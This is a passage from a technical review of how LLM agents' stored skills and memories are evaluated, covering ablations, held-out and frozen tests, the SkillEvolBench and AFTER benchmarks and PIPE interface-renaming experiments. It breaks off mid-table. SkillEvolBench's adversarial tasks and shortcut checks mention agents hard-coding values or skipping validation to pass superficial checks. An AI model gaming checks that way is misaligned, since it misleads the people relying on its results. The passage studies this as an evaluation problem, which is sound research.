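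Without any experience, the average was 53.0%. In all six combinations, skills from successful runs beat that baseline and skills from failed runs fell below it. An agent that often fails may therefore learn little from its own runs.

Feedback about which runs succeeded also matters. In one setting with three successful runs and two failed ones, Gemini succeeded 74.6% of the time when the skill's writer had this feedback and 40.0% when it didn't.

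A short plan based only on the task's instructions shows roughly how much advice helps without any experience. On 26 command-line tasks, agents succeeded 47.7% of the time with such a plan, 62.3% with workflows and 79.2% with skills, so short advice alone was not enough to match skills. But if a skill comes from successful runs of the same task the agent then repeats, it may contain much of the solution, and a high score would be evidence only at level 2.

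### Changing what the stored text says

If an agent relies on a skill's content, changing the content should change what the agent does. Suppose its notes set the invoice limit at 2% above the order, and an experimenter changes this to 5%. An agent that follows the notes will start approving invoices 4% above the order. If it keeps rejecting them, it is getting the limit from somewhere else.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on four agent systems. Three store summaries as well as raw records of past runs, and the fourth stores only summaries. The researchers emptied the stored text, shuffled the steps in records, damaged the wording of summaries, inserted material from unrelated tasks, or replaced summaries with meaningless symbols.

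Changes to the raw records usually lowered success sharply. The system G-Memory, using the model Qwen3-235B, completed 78.4% of a set of simulated household tasks. Success fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced its example records with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6% when they replaced its summaries with meaningless symbols. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.2 and, in another system, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

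A large drop in success after replacing a record can overstate how much the original helped, because an irrelevant replacement can mislead the agent. Emptying the records that G-Memory's agents had collected themselves lowered success by only 6.8 points. Altering a record tests whether the agent depends on its content, but measuring the record's benefit requires a condition without it.

Comparing an agent with and without a stored skill isn't enough to show that the skill's content helps. With ReasoningBank, which stores only summaries, agents did worse on four groups of web tasks when the summaries were removed. But replacing the summaries with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made little difference and sometimes slightly improved the score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or format of the text may have helped more than its meaning.

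Stored notes can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, and these effects can cancel out in an average score. In one shopping task, a stored note advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, skipped the details and gave a wrong answer about a refund. Without the note, it opened the order and found the right amount. In this case the note clearly influenced the agent, even though it made the result worse.

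Many summaries may be too vague to matter. One example in the paper advises the agent to check a person's exact name if search results are ambiguous, which a capable model might do anyway. The damage to the wording in that example also left most of the advice readable. The model could still have followed it, so the irrelevant text and the symbols are stronger tests.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues also gave agents a collection that always contained the right skill and increased its size from 5 skills to 100. The share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. This shows that success barely depended on how precisely the agents chose. It doesn't prove that the right skills were useless, because agents with 100 skills still opened most of the right ones, along with many others.

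### Tools that a stronger model wrote

An agent can also benefit from knowledge that another model put into a skill. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three systems for web tasks. WALT uses tools that GPT-5-mini wrote after exploring each website. SkillWeaver uses tools that GPT-4o made by turning its own practice runs into functions. Hybrid-Agent uses programming interfaces that human developers built. The researchers gave each set of tools to five models.

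The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, on WebArena and then on VisualWebArena.

| Model using the tools | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 / −0.9 | −1.8 / −3.5 | +13.4 / +3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.2 / +1.6 | +1.3 / −1.6 | +19.6 / +8.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 / +0.8 | −2.4 / −3.6 | +16.5 / +4.0 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +4.9 / +2.5 | −0.7 / −1.7 | +14.6 / +5.9 |
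| GPT-5-nano | +4.2 / +7.1 | +2.1 / +2.0 | +12.4 / +5.5 |

The human-built interfaces helped every model. WALT's tools helped the three models that did worse than GPT-5-mini when tested without tools, although Grok was only slightly worse and gained little. SkillWeaver's tools consistently helped only GPT-5-nano, the one model clearly weaker than GPT-4o. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools bring consistent gains only if the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them.

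They then varied which model wrote the tools, testing each system on one website. With tools written by GPT-5, GPT-5-nano's success rate rose from 9.9% to 17.6% in SkillWeaver and from 17.5% to 29.8% in WALT. GPT-5 improved by only one or two tasks in each system when it used its own tools, from 43.4% to 44.5% in SkillWeaver and from 47.4% to 48.2% in WALT. With its own tools, GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 percentage points in SkillWeaver but lost 5.3 in WALT.

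This pattern fits a transfer of knowledge between models better than an agent's own learning. Without its tools, GPT-5 starts every task with no memory of exploring the website, so the tools should have helped it if that exploration had taught it something it needed. GPT-5-nano gains because the tools contain steps that it often gets wrong but that GPT-5 can usually work out alone. Chalef and colleagues also passed skills from a stronger model to cheaper ones in their main experiment. Similarly, SkillsBench's curated skills can pass on human expertise.

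GPT-5 gained little from the model-written tools even though it had room to improve, as the human-built interfaces raised its WebArena score by 13.4 points. However, those interfaces give direct access to a website's functions, while most of the model-written tools repeat actions that an agent could take in the browser. The model-written tools may also have been poor, since many of SkillWeaver's were so specific that no model called them during the WebArena tests. An agent might learn more from its own experience if it had a better way to write tools.

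### When a general skill adds nothing

A stored skill can also be general but add nothing because the model already follows the same procedure. Script P checks invoices correctly, but a model that already converts the currency and applies the 2% rule would make the same decisions without it. Removing the script, or replacing it with irrelevant text that the model ignores, wouldn't change the score.

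Some evidence suggests that stored skills help less when a model's training already covers the task. Zhao and colleagues found that altering an agent's stored experience had little effect on questions the model could answer largely from its training. On one test, the system ExpeL, using Qwen3-32B, answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with its original experience and between 63 and 65 after each alteration. In SkillsBench, skills raised pass rates by 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model's training already covers the field.

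A zero gain is therefore weak evidence that a skill is narrow. It is evidence against the agent having learned something it previously lacked, at least if the agent opened the skill and had room to improve. Giving the same skill to a model that fails without it would show whether the skill contains useful information. But even if that model improved, the skill might not be general, and the agent that wrote it might not have learned anything new.

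### A skill can matter and still be a shortcut

The most convincing evidence that a skill matters comes from both removing it and altering it. The skill's content is affecting the result if the score falls when the experimenter removes the skill and stays low when irrelevant text of equal length replaces it, and if the agent's decisions follow a specific change to the skill's rule. Crediting the agent's own experience also requires the skill to beat one that the same model wrote before that experience. To show that distilling the experience helped, the experimenter must find that the skill beats the raw records too.

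Script S could pass all of these tests. Suppose a weak model gets about half of the 20 fixtures right by guessing, then gets all 20 right after receiving the note "Approve only invoices from supplier A." Without the note, or with an equally long text about office furniture, it goes back to guessing. If the experimenter changes "A" to "B" in the note, the model starts approving supplier B's bad invoices. The note might also work better than the raw records because it is shorter. It might work better than any note written before the model saw the fixtures, because only the fixtures reveal that supplier A is reliable.

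These comparisons would correctly show that the note caused the higher score, and even that the note came from experience. But they can't reveal the shortcut, because they use only invoices for which the supplier's name happens to give the right answer.

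## Tests on held-out tasks

Held-out tasks can expose a shortcut such as script S, which uses only the supplier's name, but only if they differ from the practice tasks in a way that makes the shortcut fail. Papers use "held-out" for anything from another invoice in the same batch to a website the agent has never opened.

### What is new in the test

A tester can hold out at least six different things.

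| What is new | Example after practice on euro invoices |
|---|---|
| Instance | Another invoice from the same suppliers and month |
| Task type | A credit note instead of an invoice |
| Website or application | The same check in a different purchasing system |
| Professional role | An auditor's search for duplicate payments in the same invoices |
| Domain | An insurance claim that the agent must check against a policy |
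| Model | The same check by another language model with the stored script |

The order is only rough. A new purchasing system that looks like the old one may be easier for the agent than a credit note in the old system. A new model differs from the other five because the task itself stays the same. (Changing only names or formats within a familiar application is another kind of test again.)

Benchmarks differ in what they hold out from training. For *Mind2Web* (2023), Deng, Gu and colleagues collected tasks on 137 real websites and made three test sets, one with new tasks on websites from the training data, one with new websites in familiar domains such as travel and shopping, and one with new domains. The models they trained did clearly worse on new websites than on familiar ones, but about as well on new domains as on new websites. Unfamiliar websites seem to have caused more difficulty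 than unfamiliar domains.

ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, has a "seen" test set that uses rooms from the training data and an "unseen" one that uses new rooms. Each task in AppWorld's harder test set requires at least one application that doesn't appear in the training tasks.

A test set labelled "unseen" can still contain familiar kinds of task. ALFWorld's unseen tasks take place in new rooms, but they belong to the same six types as the training tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) compared embeddings of 506 ALFWorld instructions. Seen and unseen instructions were almost as similar to each other (0.3186 on average) as instructions from the same set (0.3227). A good score on the unseen set is therefore evidence that an agent can handle new rooms, not that it can handle new kinds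 of task.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) propose in *AI Agents That Matter* that the held-out set must match the generality of the claim about the agent. For an agent that does one task on one kind of data, new examples from the same source are enough. If the agent is also claimed to handle changing conditions, the examples must come from a different source. Testing an agent for a whole domain, such as web browsing, requires held-out tasks, and testing a general-purpose agent requires held-out domains.

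One example is SteP, a web agent that uses workflows people wrote for WebArena's sites. To open a user's profile on the simulated Reddit, it adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This works for every profile on that site, so testing the agent on more tasks there can't show whether it could find a profile on another site.

### Freezing the agent before the test

If an agent keeps storing lessons during a test, the test tasks become practice. Suppose the agent uses script S on ten invoices from new suppliers, where five of the invoices should be approved, and learns after each one whether it was right. It wrongly rejects the first good invoice, works out the real rule and judges the other nine correctly. Its score of nine out of ten is a fair measure of how fast it learns from feedback, but it would have scored only five with the skill it had before the test.

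In a frozen test, the agent's memory, skills and weights can't change. The agent can still read an error message and try again within a task, so the score measures the agent and its skill together. Researchers need a separate validation set to choose between versions of a skill library, so that test results don't influence the choice.

Research on web agents hasn't always separated practice tasks from test tasks. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out that some earlier systems, including Agent Workflow Memory, either learned online with access to the test requests or needed good demonstrations in advance. ContinualSkillBench, where the grader gives feedback after every task, also measures learning during the sequence. This is reasonable to measure, but it can't show how well a finished skill works on the next task.

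### What the model knew beforehand

A held-out task can differ from the tasks an agent learned its skills on and still be covered by the model's training data. One of WebArena's sites runs GitLab, a real program for managing software projects, and language models' training data includes a great deal about GitLab. An agent that learned its skills on a shopping site may do well on GitLab tasks because of the model's training.

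Testing the same model without the skill helps separate the skill's effect from prior knowledge, which raises both scores. But prior knowledge also makes each success weaker evidence that the skill carried over. Suppose the agent would complete a held-out task 95% of the time if its skill carried over. If the model completes it 90% of the time without the skill, a success multiplies the odds that the skill carried over, rather than having no effect on the task, by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. If the model succeeds 20% of the time without the skill, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75.

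As a benchmark ages, its held-out tasks become less likely to be new to the models tested on it. Mind2Web's test sets were new relative to its designers' training data, but a later model may have been trained on text about the held-out websites, or even on the benchmark's own tasks, before anyone gives it a skill. OpenAI's audit found this kind of exposure in SWE-bench Verified. New tasks lower the risk, though a model's training data may still cover the software they involve.

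### From practice to frozen deployment

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, combined a frozen test with several kinds of held-out task. They wrote 180 new tasks in six environments, such as debugging code, calling online services and scheduling. Each environment has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure. In one family, for instance, an agent has to collect every record from a service that returns its results in numbered pages. The experiment has four stages:

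1. **Learning.** The agent tries a basic task, one that requires something extra, and one that looks different but needs the same procedure. A separate model call receives a summary of each eligible attempt with the grader's feedback, and can write or revise a skill.
2. **Freezing.** After the learning tasks for the whole environment, the library becomes read-only.
3. **Deployment.** The agent faces three harder tasks in each family. The context-shift task hides the need for the skill inside a broader request. The adversarial task offers a shortcut that would pass a superficial check. The composition task needs the skill together with others.
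4. **Replay.** The agent repeats the original learning tasks with the frozen library.

Hidden tests check the agent's results, and further checks search its work for signs of shortcuts, such as hard-coded values or skipped validation.

The researchers tested ten models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). The table gives average success rates in percent. In one version of the experiment, once the agent had its first skill, its skills changed only after failures, while in the other they could change after every learning attempt.

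| Tasks | No skills | Skills revised after failures | Skills revised after every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks, replayed with the final skills | 40.1 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Context shift | 38.3 | 37.0 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial | 43.7 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| Composition | 22.0 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| All three deployment tests | 34.7 | 32.1 | 35.1 |

Agents without skills had nothing to replay, so their figure in the first row comes from one ordinary pass through the learning tasks.

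With skills revised after failures, seven of the ten models beat that figure in replay, but only one did better in deployment and eight did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 38.9% to 48.9% on the learning tasks but fell from 30.0% to 20.0% on composition. Each deployment test has only 30 tasks, so that fall is three tasks, and a single model's result could easily be chance. The adversarial results are more consistent, as six models did worse with these skills, three did the same and one improved. Revising after every attempt reversed some of the decline, but the average on adversarial tasks was still lower than without skills.

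Skills that fit the practice tasks too closely are probably part of the explanation, but the agents also hadn't learned much that could transfer. The gain was small even in replay, which, like the second run in EvoClawBench, uses tasks whose feedback helped to shape the skills. The average replay gain of 4.0 points amounts to fewer than four of the 90 learning tasks.

Incomplete skills prepared by people didn't help either. Lei and colleagues gave some agents a skill that covered the basic procedure but deliberately left gaps. Without revision, these skills lowered the average deployment score by 2.4 points and hurt seven of the ten models. SkillsBench found large gains from human-curated skills, but those were meant to be complete. Agents given partial advice may stop where the advice stops. If so, the poor results come partly from how agents use skills, as well as from how they write them.

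Agents did better with records of earlier attempts than with their own skills. Those given condensed records from the same family averaged 48.2% in replay and 37.6% in deployment, including 44.7% on adversarial tasks and 25.7% on composition. Lei and colleagues conclude that agents lose useful details when they turn records into skills. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the harness selected records from the right family, while agents with skills had a library for the whole environment and may have had more trouble finding the right material.

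This result seems to conflict with *Demystifying Agent Skills*, where skills did better than cleaned-up records, but only when some of the runs they came from had succeeded. In SkillEvolBench, agents failed more than half of the learning tasks, so much of their material came from failed runs.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether the skills were simply too short. They required each revision to add or update a script, a reference document or a template. The libraries grew, but the average deployment score with self-written skills was 1.1 points lower than without any skills.

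Differences between environments were much larger than any effect of skills. Average deployment scores differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest environments, and by 5.4 points between the best and worst methods. No agent solved any of the five composition tasks in communication and scheduling, whatever kind of memory it had, so those tasks, a sixth of the composition test, couldn't be used to tell a good skill from a bad one.

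### New tasks, roles and models at work

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTER, a benchmark that looks at transfer between jobs. Its 382 workplace tasks cover six roles, including data scientist, project manager and software engineer, and 22 skills, such as handling PDF files or writing database queries. The researchers adapted 56 of the tasks from existing sources and designed the other 326. For each combination of role and skill, half the tasks are for practice, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test.

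The paper's best-known figures are a 2.8-point gain from skills and a further 5.2-point gain from refining them once. These gains come from different experiments, neither of which tests transfer.

In the first test, 13 models each received a task and a skill text in a single call, without tools or retries. Each skill had two versions, one handcrafted and one written by a frontier model as a broad reference guide. The 2.8-point gain is measured against using no skill, and counts the better version for each model. Nearly all of the gain came from the model-written guides, since the handcrafted skills left the average almost unchanged. No agent had learned anything from experience at this stage.

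In the second experiment, OpenAI's coding agent Codex revised the handcrafted skills once, and three Qwen models then used the revised versions. The share of tasks completed in full rose by 3.7, 6.7 and 3.8 points. Those gains average 4.7 points, but the paper gives 5.2, which matches the midpoint of their range. The comparison covers 111 tasks, but the paper doesn't state that they were separate from the tasks Codex used for its revision. The two headline gains shouldn't be added to make eight points, because the revision started from the handcrafted skills, which had hardly helped.

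Another experiment did use held-out tasks. Five systems revised the handcrafted skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations after practising on either one task or five tasks. A single Qwen model then used each set of skills. The table shows the percentage-point change in the average share of checks passed, compared with the handcrafted versions.

| System | One practice task: practice | One practice task: held-out | Five practice tasks: practice | Five practice tasks: held-out |
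|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| Mem-p | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

The practice score was a poor guide to performance on held-out tasks. EvoSkill gained the most on a practice task but did worse on held-out ones, while Hermes gained modestly in practice and had the best held-out result.

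Three of the five systems did better on held-out tasks after practising on five tasks instead of one, presumably because varied examples rule out more shortcuts. In a separate test of presentation and spreadsheet skills, practice on several tasks beat practice on one in all eight comparisons, by 5.5 to 30.7 points. But that test used only three held-out tasks per skill, so the exact sizes of the gains mean little.

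Transfer between roles was worse. Belikova and colleagues evolved the PDF skill separately for project managers and data scientists. Each version improved results in its own role, by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other. The managers' tasks involved summaries for executives, while the data scientists' tasks involved extracting data from the files. Perhaps neither version is a shortcut, and "PDF skill" refers to two different procedures. If so, it would be a mistake to claim that the agent has learned to "handle PDFs". The result covers one skill and probably few tasks, since the final test sets contain only a quarter of the tasks in each combination.

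To test transfer between models, the researchers built skills from the records of one model or of several. Skills from several models reached 73.1% on the test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for those from a single model. Mixing records may cancel out one model's habits, much as varied tasks cancel out accidents of a particular file. However, this test changed which models supplied the records, not the kind of work.

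### Finding the right experience under new names

A general skill doesn't help on a new task if the harness can't retrieve it. Harnesses often search by embeddings, as Voyager's did, and embeddings can put too much weight on the words in a request. Cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet is relevant experience for cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer, but the search may miss it because the two requests name different objects.

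Krishnan tested this step alone, using 78 records of ALFWorld tasks and 36 requests, half involving familiar objects and half involving objects that didn't appear in the records. For each request, a search method picked five records, and GPT-5 judged whether each one showed a relevant procedure. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant records are ranked near the top. If the first and third of the five records are relevant, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83.

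| Search method | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords | 0.780 | 0.456 |
| BM25, a weighted keyword search | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| Embedding of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 |
| Embedding of the actions and task details | 0.794 | 0.565 |
| Embedding of a model-written summary | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| Embedding of the actions, details and summary | 0.844 | 0.592 |

For the summaries, GPT-5 described each record without naming its objects, such as finding an item, heating it and storing it. Of the six methods, this one scored lowest on familiar objects but highest on new ones. Adding the object names gave the best score on familiar objects but a lower score on new ones than leaving them out. The names seem to help when the objects stay the same but lower performance when they change.

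Krishnan also argues that the embeddings lose the order of the actions. The software averages the vectors for all the tokens in a record, so "take the apple, then heat it" can have a vector close to that of the same steps in reverse. Summarizing the record removes many of the irrelevant words that interfere with the search, but doesn't solve the loss of order.

The evidence is thin, with only 18 requests in each column. Some of the requests with new objects also had fewer relevant records, which could lower every method's score. This shortage wouldn't easily explain why the summaries held up better, because all the methods faced the same requests. Krishnan later built a fairer set of 40 requests with enough relevant records for each, but didn't try the summaries on it because of the cost.

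GPT-5's judgements are another weak point, because on 200 pairs of requests and records their agreement with human annotators was 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better retrieval also doesn't always lead to more completed tasks, as *Demystifying Agent Skills* showed in its experiment with growing skill collections.

### Another model is not another website

In papers that claim it, transfer often means that a second model can use the first one's skills. In SkillWeaver, for example, an agent running on GPT-4o spent 160 rounds on each website building a library of functions. Using the library for each task's site raised the agent's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. The same libraries raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 9.2% to 14.1%.

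The benchmark's tasks were held out, since the agent hadn't practised on them, but both models worked on the sites that GPT-4o had already explored. Zheng and colleagues describe their results as generalization across websites because the agent improved on all five WebArena sites, and on three of four live ones, without any site-specific instructions apart from the libraries. The method of building a library worked across websites, but each library was used only on its own site.

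On live websites, SkillWeaver raised success from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more of the 57 tasks. One of its functions identifies pills by opening a fixed address on Drugs.com, clicking a link called "Agree and Continue" and filling in the imprint, colour and shape. Another model can call this function as easily as GPT-4o can, but on a different pharmacy website the function would send the browser back to Drugs.com.

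Mem-p, which did well on practice tasks in AFTER, stores both detailed steps and more general scripts. Its designers tested it on travel planning and ALFWorld, and also gave a weaker model the memory that a stronger one had built. The second test changes the model but not the kind of task. *Skill-Pro* (2026) at least separates these types of transfer by reporting results within a domain, across tasks and across agents.

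Testing a written skill with a new model can show that the skill depends on how one particular model reads it, but it can't show a fault in the rule itself. The accounts department could give script S to ten other models and report perfect transfer across models on the original 20 fixtures, even if its rule were wrong. A test of whether a web skill carries over to other sites would build the skill on one site, freeze it and use it on another without exploring again. SkillWeaver's experiments on WebArena and the four live sites don't include that test.

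## Tests that change the interface but keep the task

A held-out website differs from a familiar one in many ways at once, so a lower score there doesn't show what the agent was relying on. An interface perturbation changes only names or formats, without changing the task or the effects of each action. An agent that still gets a description of every action should score as well as before if it acts on what the actions do, but worse if it memorised the old names.

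Suppose an accounts department's agent records each decision by writing "approve" or "reject". A tester renames "approve" to "accept", or even "z1", but keeps the description "clears the invoice for payment". An agent that reads the description can use the new name, while one trained on thousands of records containing "approve" may keep writing the old one. But the test can't detect a shortcut such as approving only supplier A's invoices, because an agent can apply that rule just as well under the new names.

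Renaming is especially useful for agents that store what they learn in their weights, which nobody can read.

### How PIPE renames actions

Developers often train agents by recording a stronger model's actions on tasks and fine-tuning another model to reproduce them. This is called trajectory-based supervised fine-tuning. If the test has the same interface as the recordings, the trained model can succeed either by understanding the tools or by repeating strings it saw in training.

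Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, introduced PIPE, the Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation, to distinguish general procedures from narrow shortcuts. They applied it to 16 environments from two benchmarks, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. These include household tasks, databases, word games and a simulated shop.

PIPE puts a layer of software between the agent and the environment. The layer replaces the names in the agent's instructions and in later messages, then translates the agent's replies back, so the environment itself doesn't change. Old names produce an error. Each agent is tested on three versions:

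- The original interface.
- Synonyms, such as "navigate to" for "go to". Several reviewers checked that the meaning stayed the same.
- Meaningless symbols, such as z1 and z2, with the descriptions still in place.

If s₀ is the original score, s₁ the score with synonyms and s₂ the score with symbols, the average change is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2 − s₀

A negative Δ means that the agent did worse after renaming. (The paper also defines the gap with the opposite sign, but its result tables use this version.)

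The largest drops came on AgentBench's version of WebShop, where an agent searches for a product that meets a customer's requirements. The test renamed only two actions, "search" and "click". The AgentLM models in the table are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on recordings from AgentBench's environments, and Agent-FLAN's training data also came from those environments.

| Model | Fine-tuned on recordings | Original | Synonyms | Symbols | Δ |
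|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |
| AgentLM-7B | Yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.40 | −53.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | Yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | −57.4 |
| AgentLM-70B | Yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 | −49.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 | −39.3 |

With the original interface, AgentLM-14B seemed better at the shopping task than GPT-3.5. After two words in the interface changed, AgentLM-14B could hardly do the task, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better than before.

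The effect varied between environments and models. On database tasks, AgentLM-70B's score fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms, but AgentLM-14B's stayed at 38. The table has no results for Llama 2 without this fine-tuning, only for OpenAI's models. Those results show that the renamed shop was still usable, but not how Llama 2 would have performed before fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuned agents kept after renaming

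Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 3 models on AgentGym's recordings and compared each model before and after training. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores in three environments, including SciWorld, which involves simulated science experiments.

| Environment | Qwen3-8B | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before fine-tuning | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
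| WebShop | After fine-tuning | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| SciWorld | Before fine-tuning | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| ALFWorld | Before fine-tuning | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld | After fine-tuning | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

On WebShop, the model kept most of its gain from fine-tuning when the actions were renamed, so it must have learned something about shopping there beyond the names of two actions. On SciWorld, fine-tuning added 26.1 points with the original names, but only 11.8 with synonyms and 8.7 with symbols. On ALFWorld, fine-tuning added five points on the original interface, but under both renamings the fine-tuned model did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

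Under both renamings, all four fine-tuned models still outscored their untrained versions on WebShop and SciWorld, but on ALFWorld they did so in only two of eight comparisons. A fine-tuned agent can therefore learn a useful procedure and also come to depend on familiar names, and a single score on the original interface does not separate the two.

The untrained version also helps to measure the dependence. On SciWorld, Qwen3-8B's average change was −7.0 before fine-tuning and −22.9 afterward. Renaming seems to make SciWorld somewhat harder for this model anyway, so the extra loss associated with fine-tuning is

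−22.9 − (−7.0) = −15.9 points

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. This fits SciWorld, which has 26 renamed terms, and ALFWorld, which has 13. But the AgentLM models collapsed on WebShop, which has only two, so the number of actions can't be the whole explanation.

More training sometimes reduced the model's dependence on the old names. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentBench's recordings for eight passes through the data. Its database score at first rose on the original interface and fell on the renamed ones, but with further training the scores on the renamed interfaces recovered and the gap narrowed. On SciWorld, the gap persisted through all eight passes. A developer who chose a version only by its score on the original interface could therefore pick one that depends heavily on the old names.

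### Other reasons for a drop

GPT-5-mini hadn't been fine-tuned on these recordings, yet its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when symbols replaced the action names. A drop after renaming therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught an agent to memorise names. Perhaps the symbols made it harder to produce a valid command, or the model already had habits from its original training.

The symbols probably didn't make the shop unusable, since the other untrained controls, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.5 and 38.3 with them. GPT-5-mini's collapse seems to come from something particular to that model or to how it interacted with this setup.

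Testing an agent with several kinds of renaming can narrow down why it fails. An agent that fails only with symbols may depend on the ordinary meaning of an action's name instead of reading its description. GPT-5-mini fits this pattern on AgentBench, where it scored 34.2 with synonyms. But its score on AgentGym's version of WebShop fell from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and to 7.3 with symbols, so that explanation doesn't account for both results.

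Synonyms can also be harder than symbols. On AgentGym's WebShop, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 85.8 with the original names, 50.6 with synonyms and 75.0 with symbols. One possible reason is that "press", unlike "z2", is close enough to "click" to trigger the behavior learned in fine-tuning.

### Obsolete names in failed runs

Logs of failed runs can provide more direct evidence. In one WebShop run, a fine-tuned agent wrote "click" after the layer had changed the action to "press". The environment replied that "click" was invalid and should be replaced with "press", but the agent wrote "click" again. In an ALFWorld run, an agent kept writing "go to" after similar corrections.

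Gu and colleagues counted these obsolete calls in the AgentGym environments. With synonyms on SciWorld, Gemma 3 4B made 0.15 obsolete calls per task before fine-tuning and 13.22 afterward, while Qwen3-8B went from 0.01 to 3.69. On WebShop, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B made 4.02 per task with synonyms and 0.09 with symbols, which matches its lower score with synonyms.

GPT-5-mini's score on AgentGym's WebShop fell by about two-thirds, even though it almost never called actions by their old names. Repeating those names therefore can't explain the drop.

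A model's old habits don't always come from the recordings. In the database environment, the synonym test changed the standard label for a block of SQL code from "sql" to "query". Even before any fine-tuning on the recordings, Gemma 3 4B kept using the old label, making 6.91 obsolete calls per task, and its score fell from 9 to 1. The usual label appears throughout public code and documentation, so the model probably learned it during its original training. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what the fine-tuning changed, but both versions may share an older shortcut.

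### Interface Reliance

An agent that can use both sets of names may still prefer the old ones. To measure this preference, Gu and colleagues gave agents both the original names and the synonyms, and either would work. They then calculated Interface Reliance, or IR, over K tasks:

IR = exp[(1/K) × Σ log((n_ori + α) ÷ (n_syn + α))]

For each task, n_ori is the number of calls that use the original names, and n_syn is the number that use synonyms. The constant α, normally set to 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and an IR of 3 means roughly three calls with original names for each call with a synonym.

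The logarithm stops one long task from dominating the result. Suppose an agent makes one synonym call on the first task and 20 original calls on the second. The two ratios are (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

An agent might also favour whichever names appear first in its instructions. The researchers counterbalance this by running the tests twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first. (The main text averages the calls from the two runs before calculating IR, while the appendix averages the two logarithmic scores, which can give slightly different results.)

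On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 4B's IR from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65. These increases are consistent with both models' performance losses after renaming and with their obsolete calls.

On AgentBench's WebShop, however, the two AgentLM models tested had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, even though AgentLM models' performance had collapsed there when only the new names worked. An IR close to 1 can mean that an agent uses both names equally or that it makes few recognised calls with either. If both counts are zero, the ratio is (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 1. IR therefore needs to be read alongside the agent's score and number of valid calls.

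IR can also be high without this kind of fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 on operating-system tasks, where one choice was between "bash", the usual name of a command-line program, and "exec". A preference for the familiar word isn't a problem if the agent can use the other one when it has to.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

An agent's training method may affect how much it depends on names. In an experiment called OpenAgent, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate correct recordings. They trained another with reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks itself and received rewards for correct answers and valid formatting.

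The tasks involved finding information about places in Beijing, such as finding a location from a phone number or calculating a ticket price. The researchers replaced place names and phone numbers with invented ones, so the model had to use its 12 tools. They trained it on 6,050 tasks and tested it on 880 others from a separate part of the database.

The researchers then changed the user's query, the available actions, the observations that tools return, or the whole domain. The table gives accuracy in percent for the final versions. Where they changed one tool at a time, the figure is an average over three tools.

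| Change | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
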